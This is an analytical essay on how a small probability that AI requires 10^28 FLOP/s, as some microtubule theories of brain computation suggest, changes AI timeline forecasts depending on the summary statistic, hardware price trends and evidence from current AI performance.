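A small chance that AI needs 10^28 FLOP/s can change a forecast a lot or hardly at all, depending on how the forecaster summarises the probabilities. For example, a forecaster's prior for brain compute might be a bell curve over the logarithm of FLOP/s, centred on 10^15, so that 10^14 and 10^16 are equally likely. If its standard deviation is two orders of magnitude, about two-thirds of the probability lies between 10^13 and 10^17.

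The bell curve is close to the probabilities Carlsmith gives for a model with a unit for every neuron, except at the very top. He gives a 5 percent probability to values above 10^21, compared with only about 0.1 percent under the bell curve.

### Adding a weight at 10^28

Suppose the forecaster now gives a 1 percent probability to 10^28 and scales everything else down to 99 percent to make room. That weight is about ten times what the evidence for microtubule computing supports, but it makes the effects easier to see. Three common summaries of the distribution respond very differently:

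- The arithmetic mean, which multiplies each value by its probability and adds up the results, jumps from 4×10^19 to 10^26.
- The mean of the logarithm rises from 15 to 0.99 × 15 + 0.01 × 28 = 15.13.
- The median, which has half the probability below it, barely moves. The bell curve now holds 99 percent of the probability, so the new median is the point where the original curve reaches 0.5/0.99, or 50.5 percent. Its logarithm is 15.025, which makes it 6 percent higher than before.

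| Weight at 10^28 | Arithmetic mean | Mean of the logarithm | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4×10^19 | 15 | 10^15 |
| 0.1% | 10^25 | 15.01 | 1.01×10^15 |
| 1% | 10^26 | 15.13 | 1.06×10^15 |
| 5% | 5×10^26 | 15.65 | 1.4×10^15 |
| 10% | 10^27 | 16.3 | 1.9×10^15 |

The arithmetic mean is misleading because nearly all of it comes from the least likely case. One percent of 10^28 is 10^26, and the other 99 percent of the distribution adds less than a millionth of that. Moving the whole bell curve up or down by a factor of 1,000 would leave the mean at about 10^26. But if tubulins switched every picosecond instead of every nanosecond, Tuszynski's figure would be 10^31 and the mean would be 1,000 times higher. The forecaster's distribution also gives almost no probability to values near the mean.

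A developer would give up or wait if the computing power needed turned out to be too expensive. An arithmetic mean would make sense for someone who had promised to buy enough whatever the amount, because it would give their average cost. At late-2025 chip prices, that cost would be about $1 quadrillion, or roughly ten years of the world's economic output, so nobody would make such a promise.

The median, unlike the mean, depends on how much probability lies above it and not on how far above, so 1 percent at 10^28 has the same effect as 1 percent at 10^20. The mean of the logarithm is a compromise between the two, since distance affects it but doesn't dominate it.

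### Turning FLOP/s into dates

Forecast dates also depend on the logarithm of the compute required. If the computing power a dollar buys grows at a steady rate, every tenfold increase in the requirement adds the same number of years. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 dates for brain emulation rely on this. With $1 billion instead of $1 million, a project could meet each compute requirement 11 to 19 years sooner. For 10^27 FLOP/s, the date would move from 2052 to 2041 on the price trend for supercomputers, or from 2100 to 2081 on the trend for ordinary computers.

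Hardware has since improved at a rate between those two trends. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, estimates that AI chips bought at the end of 2025 provided about 1.4×10^12 bit-operations per second per dollar. It calculates bit-operations by multiplying each chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. For the 16-bit numbers common in AI, $1 million therefore bought about 9×10^16 operations per second. It would have bought roughly that much by 2015 on the supercomputer trend, and by about 2035 on the trend for ordinary computers.

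The comparison slightly favors the new chips. The figure uses peak speed, which real programs rarely reach, and includes only the cost of the chips. Scientific supercomputers also usually work with higher-precision numbers.

Since 2023, performance per dollar has grown by about 49 percent a year, or tenfold every 5.8 years. The table extends that rate into the future.

| FLOP/s for $1 million | 2008 forecast, supercomputer trend | 2008 forecast, ordinary computers | At the rate since 2023 |
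|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 2019 | 2042 | 2032 |
| 10^22 | 2033 | 2068 | 2055 |
| 10^27 | 2052 | 2100 | 2084 |

The last column becomes less reliable further down. Epoch AI's 90 percent confidence interval for the growth rate is 36 to 66 percent a year, which alone puts the date for 10^27 anywhere from about 2072 to 2101. Growth has also been uneven, with performance per dollar nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubling as buyers switched to a new generation of chips. Nobody knows whether such a trend can last another 60 years.

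Spending has grown much faster than performance per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that buyers spent about $4 billion on AI chips in the first quarter of 2023 and $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025. According to its *Data Insights*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has multiplied by about 2.5 each year since 2024. All the chips sold in the last quarter of 2025 could perform about 5×10^21 16-bit operations per second. Reaching 10^28 operations per second would take nearly two million times as many chips and cost about a thousand years of world output.

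### When a requirement is out of reach

At the rate since 2023, $1 billion will buy 10^28 FLOP/s in about 2072, and even $1 trillion won't buy it until about 2055. In a forecast that runs to 2050, the requirement is therefore out of reach, and its exact size no longer matters. A requirement of 10^43 FLOP/s would have the same effect, and so would Penrose's claim that no computer is enough. If w is the probability that the requirement is out of reach, then for any date in the period:

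P(AI by that date) = (1 − w) × P(AI by that date, if the requirement is within reach)

For example, a 60 percent chance of success by 2045 becomes 57 percent if w is 5 percent and 59.94 percent if w is 0.1 percent.

The same formula gives the new median date. With w at 5 percent, the overall probability reaches 50 percent when the old forecast reaches 0.5/0.95, or 52.6 percent, so the new median is the old forecast's 52.6th percentile. The 90th percentile moves further, to the old 94.7th. If w is 10 percent or more, the overall probability never reaches 90 percent, so the forecast has no 90th percentile within the period. It still has a median as long as w is below 50 percent.

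Applied to the bell curve, with a fixed budget and a tenfold improvement every 5.8 years, the formula gives these delays:

| Probability that the requirement is out of reach | Delay to the median date | Delay to the 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5 days | 3 weeks |
| 1% | 8 weeks | 7 months |
| 5% | 9 months | 4 years |
| 10% | 19 months | no date in the period |

The evidence seems to support giving microtubule theories a probability of 0.1 percent, which is too low to make a practical difference to the forecast. A probability of around 5 percent would start to matter, mostly to readers who care about the forecast's late end.

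A compute requirement in the upper tail can still be within reach. At the same rate of improvement, $1 billion will buy 10^21 FLOP/s in about 2032 and 10^22 in about 2038. Most of Carlsmith's 5 percent might be for requirements like these, which would delay AI but not past the period the forecast covers. A forecaster who treated the whole 5 percent as out of reach would be too pessimistic.

Better software can normally reduce the computing power that a task takes, but this doesn't apply to 10^28, because the hypothesis behind that figure includes the premise that an AI can't do the same tasks with far less. A program that did them with a millionth of the computing power would show that premise to be false.

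### What current AI does to the weight

Evidence about what AI can already do should change w. Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds, the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false:

1. A forecaster starts with a 5 percent probability that AI needs 10^28 FLOP/s. The odds are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19.
2. AI systems then produce results that would be 20 times likelier if the hypothesis were false.
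3. The odds fall by a factor of 20, to 1 to 380.
4. The probability is now 1 in 381, or about 0.3 percent.

The same evidence would lower a starting probability of 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20,000. A forecaster who already took the performance of current AI into account when choosing the 1 in 1,000 shouldn't adjust for it again.

Knowing how much computing power leading models use helps in judging whether 20 is a reasonable factor. Companies don't publish the sizes of the best closed models, but developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, usually do. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, of which 104 billion are active for each token, a word or piece of a word. Each active parameter takes about one multiplication and one addition, so a token takes roughly 2×10^11 FLOP.

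*Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives an output speed of 52.8 tokens per second for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. At that speed, one copy of a model like Kimi K3 performs about 10^13 FLOP/s, which is the bottom of Carlsmith's ordinary range and a thousand trillion times less than 10^28. The 10^13 figure leaves out some of the computation needed to handle long documents.

The best closed models may be larger than Kimi K3, though open-weight models aren't far behind them in ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a later model in the same series, was 93 days behind the closed frontier on December 3. If a closed model had ten times as many active parameters as Kimi K3, one copy would still perform only about 10^14 FLOP/s, and 1,000 copies would perform about 10^17 FLOP/s.

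Systems of this size have proved theorems that people had failed to prove for decades, but they still fail at a lot of ordinary work. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measures how often the agent's work is at least as good as a professional's. The best score was 2.5 percent when the index came out in October 2025. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5 in 2026, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3 percent for a newer version in November. The system with the best published score therefore still falls short on nearly 60 percent of the projects, and the index covers only work that people can do on a computer.

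If every demanding mental task took anything like 10^28 FLOP/s, these results would be almost impossible, and a factor of 20 would be far too small. A defender could argue instead that only some tasks need that much, and that AI still fails at those tasks. The present results would then be less surprising, and if they were only twice as likely under the alternative, the probability would fall from 5 percent to 2.6 percent. But fewer such tasks remain each time AI scores rise, and nobody has explained why microtubules should matter for those tasks and not the others.

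This update applies to only one of the four microtubule hypotheses, fast classical processing. It affects only one premise of that hypothesis, that an AI can't do the same tasks with less compute. AI results are not evidence about whether tubulins switch a billion times a second in every neuron.

The other three hypotheses need their own calculations. AI successes lower the probability of quantum computation and non-computable collapse only if those hypotheses predict that computers will fail at particular tasks, as Penrose did for mathematics. The hypothesis that quantum events produce consciousness without adding any capability makes no prediction about performance, so AI successes don't change its probability.

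### Whether forecasters still use brain compute

Most prominent AI forecasts published in 2025 and 2026 no longer start from estimates of brain compute. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) extrapolates from benchmarks, mainly the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. Its developers think benchmarks are now better evidence about the computing power AI needs than any comparison with the brain. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, uses eight parameters, none of which is brain compute. Its forecast date depends most on how quickly software improvements get harder to find and how quickly better AI takes over more of the research.

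Some forecasting models still use brain compute. AI Futures Project describes two, Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE, that set their training requirements in the same way as Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast. GATE's median settings predict AI that can do most human work in 2034. The project says that brain-based forecasts have a surprisingly good record. Around 2000, for example, both Ray Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg predicted human-level AI for the late 2020s.

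Cotra's forecast had a median date of around 2050, which now looks too late. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, traces most of the error to her estimate of how fast software would improve, rather than to her choice of brain figure. She and Davidson expected effective compute, which combines hardware, spending and better software, to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7.

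Her estimates of the requirement ranged very widely, and one counted all the computation in animals' nervous systems throughout evolution. But the highest and lowest estimates roughly cancelled out, and using only the most plausible one barely changes the result.

By a rough calculation, uncertainty about the growth rate affects a forecast more than the microtubule question does. Closing a gap of 12 orders of magnitude takes about 22 years at a growth rate of 3.6 times a year and about 12 years at 10.7 times. Using the wrong rate can therefore move a forecast by ten years, while a 1 percent weight at 10^28 moves the median in the example by eight weeks, so a forecaster with limited time would gain more from studying the growth rate.

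The hypothesis can still affect a forecast that doesn't use an estimate of brain compute. METR expects AI to surpass human AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down. An unreachable computing requirement would be one cause of a stall. The forecaster can multiply the model's probabilities by 1 − w, as before, unless the model already includes this possibility.

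### How to include these theories in a forecast

A forecaster who takes microtubule theories into account should give each hypothesis its own probability. Fast classical processing and non-computable collapse reduce the probability of AI by a given date in the same way, but different evidence bears on each, and a reader who sees only their combined probability can't tell which part to revise. Quantum computation should be separate too, because a large enough quantum computer might meet its requirement.

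Forecasters should calculate averages and spreads from the logarithm of the FLOP/s, or they can report the median and other percentiles. The arithmetic mean depends almost entirely on the largest estimate included.

The forecaster should also publish the weight given to these theories and the forecast without them. Sandberg's 2014 model does part of this by giving dates for brain emulation assuming that emulation is feasible. Readers who think there is a 10 percent chance that it isn't can multiply his probabilities by 0.9, which they couldn't do if he had included his own doubts in the dates.

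Finally, 10^28 shouldn't serve as the top of a range. AI Impacts gives a range of published estimates from 10^12 to 10^28. If a forecaster spread probability evenly over the logarithms of that range, the median would be 10^20, and 44 percent of the probability would lie above 10^21. That median is 100,000 times higher than the one in the example, a delay of about 29 years at the recent rate of hardware improvement. Giving 10^28 a weight of 0.1 percent instead delays the median date by five days.
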